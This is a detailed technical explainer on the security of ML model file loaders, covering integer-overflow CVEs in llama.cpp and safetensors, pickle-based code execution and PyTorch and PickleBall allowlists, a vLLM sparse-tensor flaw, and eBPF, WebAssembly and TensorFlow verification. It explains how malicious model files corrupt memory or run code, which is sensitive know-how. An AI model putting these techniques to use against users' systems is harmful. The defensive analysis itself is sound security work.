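An unsigned 64-bit integer can hold any whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. When a multiplication gives a larger result, the processor keeps only the lowest 64 bits, much as a car's odometer returns to zero after its highest reading. This is integer overflow. Suppose a file contains a tensor of shape 2^32 by 2^31 whose elements take two bytes each:

2^32 × 2^31 = 2^63 elements

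2^63 × 2 bytes = 2^64 bytes, which the computer records as 0

When the computed size wraps to 0, the program reserves a buffer of 0 bytes and then copies data from the file into it, overwriting whatever lies next in memory. An attacker who controls several dimensions can often make the size wrap to a small positive number instead, so that the program gets a buffer that is too short.

Checking the result afterwards is too late, because 0 is a perfectly possible size. The program has to test the numbers before it multiplies them:

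```
if b > 0 and a > MAX / b: reject the file
size = a * b
```

MAX is 2^64 − 1, and the division drops any remainder. The quotient is the largest number whose product with b still fits, so the test rejects every overflow and nothing else. In the example, MAX / 2^31 is 2^33 − 1. The first dimension, 2^32, is smaller, so the program carries out the first multiplication and gets 2^63 elements. This is larger than MAX / 2, which is 2^63 − 1, so the program rejects the file. The llama.cpp parser already uses a test of this form on the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.

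The safetensors loader had this flaw in 2023. It multiplied the dimensions without checking for overflow, and Rust does not add that check in release builds. A header could have assigned the offsets 0 and 0 to the tensor above, and they would have matched the computed size of 0. The loader now uses Rust's checked multiplication, which detects overflow as the division test does and returns an error instead of a wrapped number.

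The loader still has one unchecked addition. To test whether the tensors fill the file, it adds the last offset, the 8 bytes of the length field and N, and compares the total with the file's length. An attacker can't make this sum wrap around to the right value, because the loader has already established that 8 + N is no more than the file's length. A wrapped sum could match only if the last offset were 2^64 or more, which is too large for the offset field. The addition is safe only because the check on 8 + N comes first, and a developer reordering the code could easily miss that.

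### The llama.cpp record

In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) disclosed an integer overflow in the llama.cpp function that parses GGUF files, with a severity score of 8.9 out of 10. A malicious file could make the program read and write outside its buffers on the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs. llama.cpp's developers fixed the flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* lists the Linux distribution's current packages as fixed.

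The fix was incomplete because another calculation in the same function could still overflow, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (March 2026). When it did, the program reserved too little memory and wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of the buffer. Vulners' *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* identifies the calculation as `mem_size`, which the developers fixed in build b8146. People who had installed the earlier fix remained exposed to the same kind of attack for up to eight months.

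Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes an overflow in `ggml_nbytes`, which calculates how many bytes a tensor needs. For certain dimensions the function returns the wrong size, so the program overflows a buffer when it processes the tensor, which could let an attacker run code. The entry states that none of Red Hat's supported products are affected but doesn't list a fixed build of llama.cpp.

The same mistake also turned up in the files llama.cpp uses to save and restore its KV cache, the intermediate results it has computed for a conversation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), published in August, covers builds b4882 to b9058, in which the restoring code multiplied a count from the saved file without checking for overflow. The entry gives a severity of 9.2, although an attacker first needs write access to the directory that holds the saved files. On a personal computer, someone with that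 access can probably do worse things already, so the flaw matters more on a server where several programs or users share the directory. The range of builds suggests that later ones are safe, but the entry does not mention a fix.

The llama.cpp maintainers' security policy had left it unclear whether they would count memory corruption by an untrusted GGUF file as a vulnerability. In practice they evidently do, since none of these four entries records an objection from them, and for the incomplete fix, NVD links to an advisory in llama.cpp's own repository.

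The Openwall advisory of May 2026 is weaker evidence. Hermes Agent, an AI system from Nous Research, found the six alleged flaws during an automated code audit, and they were posted to a public mailing list the same day. They have no CVE numbers. The advisory suggests a fix for each but includes no reply from the maintainers and no sign that they have adopted any.

The advisory's most severe claim is that the parser sets no upper limit on the alignment, so rounding up to a multiple of it can give a wrong position in the file. The advisory's arithmetic looks mistaken for 64-bit machines, because it uses a 32-bit result for one step, while the quoted code appears to store the alignment as a 64-bit number. If so, the rounding would be correct, and the program would try to read tensor data from beyond the end of the file and probably fail. An upper limit would still be sensible.

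Three of the other claims concern cases that the quoted code already handles at least in part. The claim about the Python reader is more convincing. Unlike the C++ parser, the Python reader does not limit the number of dimensions, so a single false count could make it try to read about 32 GiB. The missing limit would also mean that the project's two readers accept different files as valid.

The numbered flaws show the weakness of fixing one multiplication at a time. Dahlgren and colleagues advised Hugging Face to replace all arithmetic on untrusted values with checked versions. The same policy in llama.cpp would probably have prevented the incomplete fix, because its developers wouldn't have had to guess which calculation an attacker could reach.

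### What twelve million clean runs can show

Fuzzing is the usual way to look for such flaws without reading every line of code. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on altered copies of valid files and checks for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each file reaches, then keeps and further alters any file that reaches a new part. Developers usually add sanitizers, extra checks that the compiler inserts, because a program can write outside a buffer without crashing immediately.

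Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested how llama.cpp loads GGUF files. They made malformed files by hand, with false dimensions, offsets and allocation sizes among other changes, and the parser rejected them all. They also ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 24 hours with two sanitizers. In more than 12 million runs, there were no crashes or sanitizer reports, and no malformed file loaded.

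This seems inconsistent with the list of CVEs. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the study includes measurements from July 2026 and the researchers may well have tested a build that already had the March fix. The saved-state flaw was in code that a GGUF fuzzer would never reach, because that code reads a different kind of file.

A fuzzing campaign that finds no failures also proves less than the number of runs suggests. If each run were an independent random draw, 12 million runs without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in four million of the fuzzer's inputs cause a detectable failure. But attackers read the source code and calculate the dimensions they need, so their files aren't random draws. The campaign averaged about 139 runs per second, and at that speed, trying every value of a single 8-byte field would take over four billion years.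 Real fuzzers do much better than blind search because they favour extreme values and follow new code paths, but they can still miss an overflow that needs several exact numbers at once.

The sanitizers can miss this too. Unsigned integer wraparound is defined behaviour in C++, so the sanitizer for undefined behaviour does not report it by default. The other sanitizer, which checks memory accesses, reports an error only if the program later uses the undersized buffer.

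Ibrahim and colleagues limit the result to the files, software and settings they tested. They use it mainly to show that the privacy failures they study elsewhere in the paper did not begin with a corrupted parser. It is reasonable evidence that no easily found crashes remain. A maintainer would learn more from continuously fuzzing each new build, including the code that restores saved conversations.

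The safetensors developers use a related method called property testing. Their test program generates random valid sets of tensors, writes them to a file, reads them back and compares the results. This catches errors in ordinary use but not attacks, because all the generated files are valid. The auditors had found that existing tests ran over 87 percent of the library's lines but covered very few of the ways loading should fail. The current source code has separate tests for these failures, including those caused by false offsets, overflowing shapes and appended data.

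### Languages and proofs

The two loaders had similar overflows, but the consequences were very different, mainly because of the programming language. In safe Rust, the program checks every access to a buffer against the buffer's length. When the safetensors loader miscalculated a size and then reached past the end of the data, Rust stopped the program. In C++, the usual ways of reading a file into a buffer have no such check, so llama.cpp carried on and overwrote its own memory. Dahlgren and colleagues found no code in the core safetensors library that bypasses Rust's checks, and only a little in the part that connects it to Python.

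A memory-safe language does not make a parser correct. Rust did not prevent the overflow itself, and it is still a problem if a server stops whenever someone uploads a bad file. It also did not prevent the polyglots, which involved no memory error.

Developers can also generate a parser from a description of the format instead of writing one by hand. The auditors suggested Kaitai Struct, which produces parsers in many languages from one description. Different programs would then be more likely to read a file the same way, since their parsers would all follow the same rules. The generated code could still contain errors.

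EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, does provide such a proof. It generates C code from a description of a binary format, along with a computer-checked proof that the code never reads outside its input, that its arithmetic never overflows, and that it accepts exactly the inputs the description allows. The file is an unknown in the proof, so the proof covers every possible file, not just the ones a fuzzer tries. Before the code multiplies two numbers from the file, for instance, it must make a check that guarantees the product fits, such as the division test.

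It is possible to prove that a parser has no memory errors or overflow. EleutherAI's remark that it is impossible to prove the absence of flaws is fair for a whole library.

There seems to be no publicly known verified parser for safetensors or GGUF. GGUF looks easier to verify because its fields are already binary and have explicit lengths, although its parser has the worse record. Verifying a safetensors parser would also require verifying a JSON parser, unless Hugging Face adopted the binary header that the auditors recommended.

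A verified GGUF parser would have prevented CVE-2025-53630 and the flaw its fix left behind, since both were in the parsing function. The error in `ggml_nbytes` arose when the program calculated a tensor's size, so the parser could have stopped it only if the format's description also limited a tensor's total size. Saved conversation files would need their own description and parser.

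## Loading pickle files when they cannot be avoided

A safetensors loader can check a file's header before returning any tensors, but a pickle loader rebuilds the object by executing instructions in the file. Some users still have to load pickle files because the publisher offers nothing else or the model includes Python objects that a weights-only format can't hold. Their main protection is to limit which functions the instructions can call.

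### The pickle machine

Python's pickle module contains a small interpreter called the pickle machine. It reads instructions from the file in order and keeps values on a stack, where each instruction adds values to the top or removes them. The machine has no loops or conditional jumps. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

A pickle file that only holds data is harmless. In an example from Python's documentation, the file for the pair `(1, 2)` has six instructions. PROTO gives the format version. Two BININT1 instructions put 1 and 2 on the stack, and TUPLE2 replaces them with the pair. BINPUT stores the pair in a separate table in case a later instruction uses it, and STOP ends the program.

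More complicated objects need a function to rebuild them. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. When Python saves an object of that class, it writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, but not the function's code. The loader imports the function from whatever is installed on the user's machine and calls it with those arguments.

Python saves `range(15)`, the whole numbers from 0 to 14, this way. The table leaves out PROTO and the instructions that store values for reuse.

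| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top at the right |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins range` | Imports the module `builtins` and fetches `range` from it | `range` |
| BININT1 0 | Adds a number | `range`, 0 |
| BININT1 15 | Adds a number | `range`, 0, 15 |
| BININT1 1 | Adds a number | `range`, 0, 15, 1 |
| TUPLE3 | Packs the top three values into one | `range`, (0, 15, 1) |
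| REDUCE | Calls `range` with those arguments | `range(0, 15)` |
| STOP | Returns the top value | empty |

Loading a pickle file can call a function before the program receives the object. The file's GLOBAL instruction accepts any name that Python can import, and its REDUCE instruction calls whatever GLOBAL fetched. Python's official *pickle* documentation includes a one-line example that fetches the function for running operating-system commands and uses it to print a greeting, which an attacker could replace with a harmful command.

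Two other instructions matter for the defences below. NEWOBJ creates an instance of a class without running its usual initialization code, and BUILD sets the attributes of an object that already exists.

The command `python -m pickletools` lists a suspicious file's instructions without running them. The similar command `python -m pickle` does run them, because it has to build the object before printing it.

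Developers can restrict which classes and functions a pickle file loads by overriding `find_class`, the Python method that handles every such request. The example in Python's documentation permits five harmless classes from the `builtins` module and rejects everything else, including `eval`, which runs any Python text. Because `eval` is also in `builtins`, an allowlist of whole modules would have let it through, and Keras's first allowlist had this weakness.

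A short allowlist is practical when the developers who write it also write the code that saves the files. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes one for Megatron Core, a library for training very large models. This allowlist covers a single kind of checkpoint data and permits only plain containers, numbers and the basic PyTorch types that the saving code can produce.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

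PyTorch's `torch.load` function uses pickle by default. Version 1.13, released in 2022, added the `weights_only` setting (*Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*), which was off by default for about two years. Since version 2.6, it has been on by default unless the caller supplies a different pickle module.

The weights-only loader is a separate, more limited pickle machine. When a file refers to a class or function, the loader looks up the name in a fixed dictionary instead of importing it. The dictionary contains tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors from stored bytes, and a few standard containers. The loader also restricts some pickle instructions. According to the comment at the top of its source file in PyTorch 2.6, BUILD works on only three types and APPEND only on lists.

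This is enough for a state dict, a table that maps each parameter's name to its tensor. PyTorch recommends saving models in that form. Saving the whole model object instead produces a file that refers to the model's own class, which the default allowlist doesn't include. For old checkpoints of this kind, PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False`, which removes the protection and is only reasonable for a trusted file.

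Kellas and colleagues measured how often the default allowlist is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their Hugging Face survey and listed the functions and classes each file references, without running the files. This worked for 1,426 repositories. Of these, 219 (15.4 percent) contained at least one file that the loader would reject, and together they had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The files used 36 different functions and classes outside the allowlist, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

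The share of models that users can't load is probably lower than 15.4 percent, because a repository counted toward that figure even if only one of its files was refused. Kellas and colleagues mention fine-tuned models that come with an extra pickle file that records the training settings and isn't needed to run the model.

A user whose file is refused can extend the allowlist with `add_safe_globals`. According to PyTorch's documentation, the loader may then call the added functions, create instances of the added classes and set their state. The user has to decide whether that is safe. In a post on PyTorch's forum, *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, someone had added a NumPy function and still got an error. The first option in the error message is to set `weights_only` to `False`, which "will likely succeed". The message includes a warning to do this only if the file's source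 is trusted, but a person who just wants the model to load may do it anyway.

Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. Flair, a text-processing library, does this in its loading function because its saved models refer to Flair's own classes. One Flair model with over a million downloads triggers a warning from Hugging Face's pickle scanner. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reviewing its operations and then checking them against Flair's source code, which is far more work than most users would do.

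### Flaws behind the allowlist

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a model file run an attacker's code even with `weights_only=True`. It has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, noted in the advisory (reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*) that people used the setting because PyTorch's documentation called it safe. The setting was not yet the default, so the flaw exposed people who had turned the setting on by hand as a precaution.

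In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) disclosed another flaw in the weights-only loader, CVE-2026-24747, with a severity of 8.8. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PT Security's *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747* lists two missing checks. The loader applied SETITEM, an instruction for storing a value under a key in a dictionary, to other types as well, and it did not catch mismatches in the size of a tensor's storage, the block of memory that holds its values. PyTorch fixed both in version 2.10.0.

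The comment in the 2.6 source file lists type restrictions for BUILD and APPEND but none for SETITEM, so the developers may have overlooked that instruction. PT Security calls the flaw "fully weaponized", which is a stronger claim than the advisory makes. An attacker did not need any function outside the allowlist, only permitted operations with unchecked arguments.

The same problem affected the model server vLLM, where an attacker did not need to publish a model. vLLM lets users send prompt embeddings, the arrays of numbers that a model computes from text, instead of text. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, versions from 0.10.2 up to 0.11.1 passed these arrays to `torch.load` without sufficient validation. Anyone allowed to send such a request could crash the server and might have been able to run code on it.

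The attack used sparse tensors, which store only the non-zero values and the position of each. To convert one to an ordinary tensor, PyTorch reserves memory for the full shape and writes each value at its stated position. If a tensor has room for four values and the file gives position 1,000, PyTorch writes outside the reserved memory. PyTorch has a check for this but leaves it off by default for speed. An allowlist of types does not stop the attack, because the malicious tensor has a legitimate type and only the position stored in it is false.

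vLLM's developers needed three attempts to fix this. Version 0.11.1 turned prompt embeddings off by default but left the flaw in place for anyone who turned them on, as GitHub's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) acknowledges. The developers then switched on PyTorch's check while loading each tensor, a fix the advisory assigns to version 0.13.0.

That check has a single on-off setting for the whole program. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* explains that when vLLM loaded several embeddings at once, one load could finish and restore the old setting while another was still running. An invalid tensor could then get past the check. Version 0.26.0 fixed this, and NixOS's *vLLM* rates the flaw's severity at 6.3.

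Safetensors, a simpler format, would have avoided most of this trouble. A prompt embedding is an array of numbers with a shape, which safetensors can store without any function calls. Safetensors can't express a sparse tensor, because its loader requires each tensor's byte count to match the tensor's full shape.

### How PickleBall derives a policy

PyTorch applies the same default allowlist to every file, so the list lacks classes that some libraries define themselves. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a separate allowlist for each kind of model. It analyses the source code of the library meant to load the model, since the user has to trust that library anyway. It does not examine the model file, because an attacker controls that file.

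The program that saved the model would be a better guide, but publishers rarely release it. Kellas and colleagues argue that the class definition in the library is usually enough. Other people can reuse a model only if its parts have the types the library expects, so those types should be visible in the library's code.

PickleBall starts with the model's class and keeps a queue of classes to examine. It builds two lists, one of names that a file may import and one of functions that it may call. For each class in the queue, it applies one of two rules:

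- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to both lists. It then queues the types of that function's arguments and of any saved state.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the import list only. It then queues the subclasses and the types of all the attributes, including inherited ones.

Each class enters the queue only once, so the process ends. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the process with a toy library in which a `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. The `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a filename.

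| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | Allowed imports so far | Allowed calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__`; an attribute of type `Tensor`, which joins the queue | `Model` | none |
| `Tensor` | A `__reduce__` method that returns a function and a text string | `Model`, `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` |

A text string is a basic value that needs no import, so the queue is now empty. A file that follows this policy can create a `Model` and call one function.

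PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call because its analysis of Python is imprecise. A Python variable can hold different types at different times, so the analysis often has to include every type that might occur. For the 16 libraries in the evaluation, the import lists had between 767 and 1,816 names, although the models used only 3 to 63 of them. If a file could call everything on an import list, an attacker would have many names to choose from. The call lists had only 61 to 64 names. A file can refer to a class that is only on the import list, or create a bare instance of it with NEWOBJ, but it can't use REDUCE to call the class with arguments the attacker chose.

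PickleBall checks calls by name, so an attacker might try to import a permitted class and rename it to match a permitted function. The loader prevents this by stopping pickle's BUILD instruction from changing an object's name or module.

The analysis can also miss types, for instance when a training program attaches extra information to a finished model. When a file imports a name that is not on the list, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder, called a stub object, on the stack and records the name instead of stopping immediately. If anything later calls the placeholder or reads from it, PickleBall raises a security error. Models often carry details of the training run that are not used when the model runs, so replacing them with placeholders usually causes no trouble.

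The placeholder stays inert after loading, so an attacker can't replace one of the model's methods with a forbidden function and wait for the user to call it. But an error may appear while the model is running, possibly long after it seemed to load correctly.

### What the evaluation found

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Other researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team wrote the other two to evade scanners. A benign model counted as a success if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as it did with ordinary pickle.

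PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8 percent), while PyTorch's weights-only loader loaded 157 (62.3 percent).

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

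PickleBall offered no advantage for 12 of the 16 libraries, because PyTorch's loader already loaded all their models. Of the 95 models that PyTorch's loader refused, PickleBall loaded 46. That figure is more useful than the overall 79.8 percent to someone whose file has just been refused. The overall percentage also depends heavily on which models the researchers collected, since 76 of the 252 came from one library, and both loaders loaded all of those.

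Of the 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, which failed because they refer to some classes by a shortened module name that does not match the name in the policy. A developer could probably fix that with a table of equivalent names. Four models failed because loading them used information attached after the model was created, and another failed because it relied on a class that PyAnnote keeps only for old files. The two MeloTTS models loaded but then opened another pickle file while running, and that file called a forbidden function.

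The researchers ran the models that contained stub objects on larger sets of text, audio and images. None triggered a security error, and each gave the same results as when it was loaded normally.

PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files under every library's policy, and PyTorch's loader also stopped all of them. This shows that both allowlists stop the attacks now in circulation, which call dangerous functions such as `eval` directly. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows the policy, because none of these files was designed to get past an allowlist.

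Kellas and colleagues found that enforcing a policy with PickleBall made loading 2.62 percent slower on average than using the version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the slowdown in ordinary use would be larger. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library's developers would need to do it only when they change its code.

The evaluation also required manual work. PickleBall's Python analysis tool can't parse some newer syntax or read type information in comments, so the researchers edited roughly 10 to 100 lines of source code in each of five libraries. They include all four libraries where PickleBall did better than PyTorch's loader. The researchers also copied in missing dependencies and used the weights-only allowlist for PyTorch's own modules, which are too complex for the tool. They consider these engineering limitations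 that better analysis software would remove. Until then, users who run PickleBall on a library without this preparation may get worse results.

### Misusing what the policy permits

PickleBall limits which functions a file can call but not the arguments or the order of the calls. For example, the toy library's one permitted function opens whatever file the pickle names, so an attacker could make it open a file unrelated to the model. Kellas and colleagues compare this to attacks on compiled programs that reuse code already in memory. They know of no such attack on a PickleBall policy, but leave open whether anyone could build one.

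The flaws in PyTorch's loader and in vLLM both let attackers do damage through permitted operations. PickleBall relies on the weights-only allowlist for PyTorch's modules, so it would probably have rebuilt the same invalid sparse tensors. It also does not try to address denial of service or harmful weights.

PainPickle, a 2022 study cited by Kellas and colleagues, found ways to bypass the allowlists of many restricted pickle loaders. Against a well-implemented loader, its method consisted of inspecting the permitted functions by hand. An attacker may still find a bypass that way, but a list of 61 functions is short enough for a defender to inspect too.

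### Convert, restrict, derive or refuse

If a repository also offers safetensors weights, the user should load those instead of the pickle. If it does not, the best option is to convert the pickle to safetensors once and use the converted copy from then on. The converter has to load the pickle, so it should run in isolation and use the weights-only loader if that loader can read the file.

Someone who can't convert the file should leave `weights_only` on and use at least PyTorch 2.10.0, the first version with fixes for both flaws in the loader. If the loader rejects a file because of one or two names, it is reasonable to add them to the allowlist after reading their source code and considering the worst each function could do, given that the attacker chooses the arguments.

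A derived policy makes more sense when a library uses dozens of its own classes. PickleBall's code is public, but preparing a policy takes some work, and the policy has to match the library's version. An organisation that loads many models from the same library has more reason to do this work than someone with a single file.

If none of these options works, the user should refuse the file unless they have a strong reason to trust it. Python's documentation suggests signing pickles with a secret key to detect tampering. Signing suits a company that loads checkpoints it wrote itself. A valid signature on a stranger's file would prove only that the file hadn't changed since it was signed, and it could still contain malicious instructions.

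## Verifying a serialized program before it runs

A pickle file is a program only because its author needed a way to rebuild data, but other artifacts are meant to be programs. A SavedModel or an ONNX file holds a graph of operations that a runtime executes each time someone uses the model. Plug-ins and compiled kernels contain machine code. Developers can check some of these programs with a verifier, a separate program that tests them for a stated property before they are allowed to run.

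### Why verifiers reject safe programs

Rice's theorem, which dates from the 1950s, limits what any verifier can do. If some programs behave in a certain way, such as never deleting a file, and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way.

No checker can always tell whether a program will delete a file. Suppose a calculation touches no files, and a programmer adds a final instruction that deletes one. The new program deletes a file exactly when the calculation finishes, so a checker that could always predict the deletion could also tell whether any calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

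A verifier that always gives an answer must therefore get some programs wrong. For security, its designers choose to make it reject some safe programs so that it accepts no unsafe ones. A verifier is called sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the stated property.

The theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written, so an algorithm can easily decide whether a file contains a particular instruction. The theorem also applies only to languages that can express any computation, so a designer can make verification easier by restricting the language.

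### WebAssembly checks types on a stack

WebAssembly is a compact binary format for programs, first designed for web browsers. Its instructions work on a stack, as pickle's do. Before running a program, the engine validates it in one pass through the instructions, keeping a stack of types instead of values.

In WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm*, the rule for adding two 32-bit integers removes two I32s from the stack and adds one I32 for the result. *A Stack Machine*, an introduction to this kind of type-checking, uses the sum 3 + 4 as an example. The table compares that sum with a program in which the second number has 64 bits.

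| Valid program | Types on the stack | Invalid program | Types on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 3` | I32 | `i32.const 3` | I32 |
| `i32.const 4` | I32, I32 | `i64.const 4` | I32, I64 |
| `i32.add` | I32 | `i32.add` | Error: the top type is I64, not I32 |

The engine rejects the second program without having added anything. It also rejects an addition when the stack holds too few values.

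The validator can check the body of a loop once, however many times the loop will run. This is possible because each block of code declares which types it takes from the stack and which it leaves there, and a jump back to the start of a loop has to supply the types the loop takes.

Validation rejects some harmless programs because they break WebAssembly's typing rules. For example, the `unreachable` instruction stops the program, so a 32-bit constant and a 64-bit addition placed after it can never run, but the validator still reports an error. The specification calls the validation algorithm "sound and complete", meaning that it accepts exactly the programs that satisfy the typing rules.

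Type checking also leaves a lot unproved. An instruction that reads memory passes the type check if its address is an integer of the right size, whatever the integer's value, so the engine has to check the address when the program runs. A valid program may still loop forever or compute the wrong answer.

### The eBPF verifier also tracks values

eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A bad memory access there could compromise the whole machine, so the kernel's verifier tries to prove every access safe in advance. For this it has to reason about values as well as types.

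The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first examines the order in which instructions can run, and rejects programs with problems such as unreachable instructions. It then follows the possible paths from the first instruction, simulating how each instruction changes the registers. For each register, it records whether the value is a number or a pointer, and what a pointer points to. For numbers, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose values are known.

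If a program reads one byte from a network packet, the verifier records that its value is between 0 and 255. If the program multiplies the byte by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3,570. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test succeeds and a maximum of 8 on the other. To read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet, a program must first test that the packet has at least 14 bytes. The verifier then allows the read on the branch where that test succeeds.

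The number of paths can double at every branch, so twenty branches in a row can give more than a million paths. The verifier reduces the work by pruning. When it returns to an instruction it has already checked, it skips the rest of the path if the earlier check covered the current state. The verifier also processes at most 1,000,000 instructions, so even a safe program can't run if checking it would exceed that limit.

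The verifier also rejects some safe programs because it tracks each register separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes *n* bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − *n*, so the second always ends by byte 800. But the verifier gives both *n* and 800 − *n* the range 0 to 800. It adds the two maximums, calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

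Programmers then have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it. The error message may not help much. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that the message marks where checking stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the required proof. *Rex* avoids this verifier by having developers write kernel extensions in safe Rust, with run-time checks for properties such as termination. Safety then depends on the Rust compiler and the run-time code instead of the verifier.

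### Letting someone else find the proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, November 2025) proposes that the Linux kernel check proofs found by a solver outside it. When the kernel's BPF verifier is about to reject a program, it writes a formula that is true if the program reaches that point and the safety check fails. The solver tries to prove that the formula can never be true. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is correct, continues verifying the program.

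For the 800-byte buffer, the formula can be satisfied only if some number *n* between 0 and 800 makes *n* + (800 − *n*) greater than 800. No such number exists, and the proof of this has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, which can have more than 500,000 lines of code, because the proof checker, which has about 5,000, should reject a wrong proof. In Sun's tests, the extended verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that the existing one had rejected, and the largest proofs, of about 8 MB, took around three seconds to check.

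The proof checker itself must then be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's checker while trying to describe it formally. Some of its rules replaced an expression with another that was not always equal to it. For some steps, it read the premises but accepted the submitted conclusion without checking that it followed from them. Other bugs were memory errors. The researchers showed that someone could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted.

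Keel, a replacement for the old checker, comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible to satisfy, that its C code has no undefined behaviour or memory leaks, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. On 1,891 test certificates, it accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had refused, and was 1.3 times faster overall. The guarantee still depends on the existing eBPF verifier writing the right formula and on the C compiler working correctly.

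### What the eBPF bug record shows

That dependence matters because the verifier has had many bugs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,766 flaws in eBPF from 2016 to 2025, including 520 in the verifier. In a sample studied more closely, about half of the verifier flaws were errors in reasoning about ranges or pointer types. The totals probably overstate the danger, since 88 percent of the entries come from developers' bug fixes and only 7 percent from public vulnerability records. Many may be bugs that no attacker could use.

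CVE-2022-23222 was an exploitable bug in the eBPF verifier. Some eBPF functions return a pointer that may be null, and a program must check it for null before doing arithmetic on it. The verifier enforced this rule with a denylist of pointer types. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type that could be null, but the developers did not add it to the list, so the verifier allowed unchecked arithmetic on it. The verifier could then record a register as zero when it held another value, and an attacker could use the mismatch to read and write kernel memory. An allowlist would have blocked arithmetic on the new type until developers added it to the list.

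Most of the flaws were outside the verifier. Chen and colleagues count 1,851 in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that an accepted program calls, and 222 in the compiler, which translates the program into machine code after verification. A perfect verifier would not have prevented most of these.

A program can also be harmful without breaking any of the verifier's rules. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts. In one, a program reserves a buffer, fills part of it and sends out the whole buffer, including leftover kernel addresses. The verifier allows this for privileged tracing programs. It checks that the program may access the buffer, but does not require the program to check how much of the buffer was filled.

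### TensorFlow graphs that reach files and the network

TensorFlow has no verifier for SavedModel graphs comparable to the eBPF verifier. Checking types wouldn't be enough, because an operation that reads a file can have correct types.

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu and colleagues looked for TensorFlow functions that an attacker could use. They first found 1,083 persistent functions in version 2.15.0. TensorFlow stores these functions in the saved model, so they run on the machine of whoever uses the model. The researchers then used language models to classify what each function can do, and found capabilities that included file access and network messages. They used 20 of the functions to build four demonstration attacks, which leak a file, reveal the user's IP address, run arbitrary code and give the attacker a shell on the machine. Two model hubs and a scanning tool missed all four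 attacks.

The most dangerous functions may not have suspicious names. According to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), scanners can easily flag `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, so an attacker would prefer a function meant for a task such as printing or debugging that can also access files. A denylist compiled from names and documentation would miss such a function.

An allowlist of operators is a better defence. A checker can go through the graph, including any nested functions, and reject the file if any operator is not on the list. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the checker examines what the file contains rather than how the program behaves. The checker will again reject some safe models, such as a text model that reads its vocabulary from a file. Whoever writes the list also has to examine everything each operator can do.

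Even a good allowlist depends on the code that implements the operators it permits. The sparse tensors that crashed vLLM had a permitted type but invalid indices, and a graph can also pass bad arguments to a permitted operator. TensorFlow's maintainers treat memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if someone can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model, so they don't promise to fix an operator that fails only when a hostile graph calls it. TensorFlow's eager mode, the default in version 2, also skips the functions that infer tensor shapes and any checks inside them.

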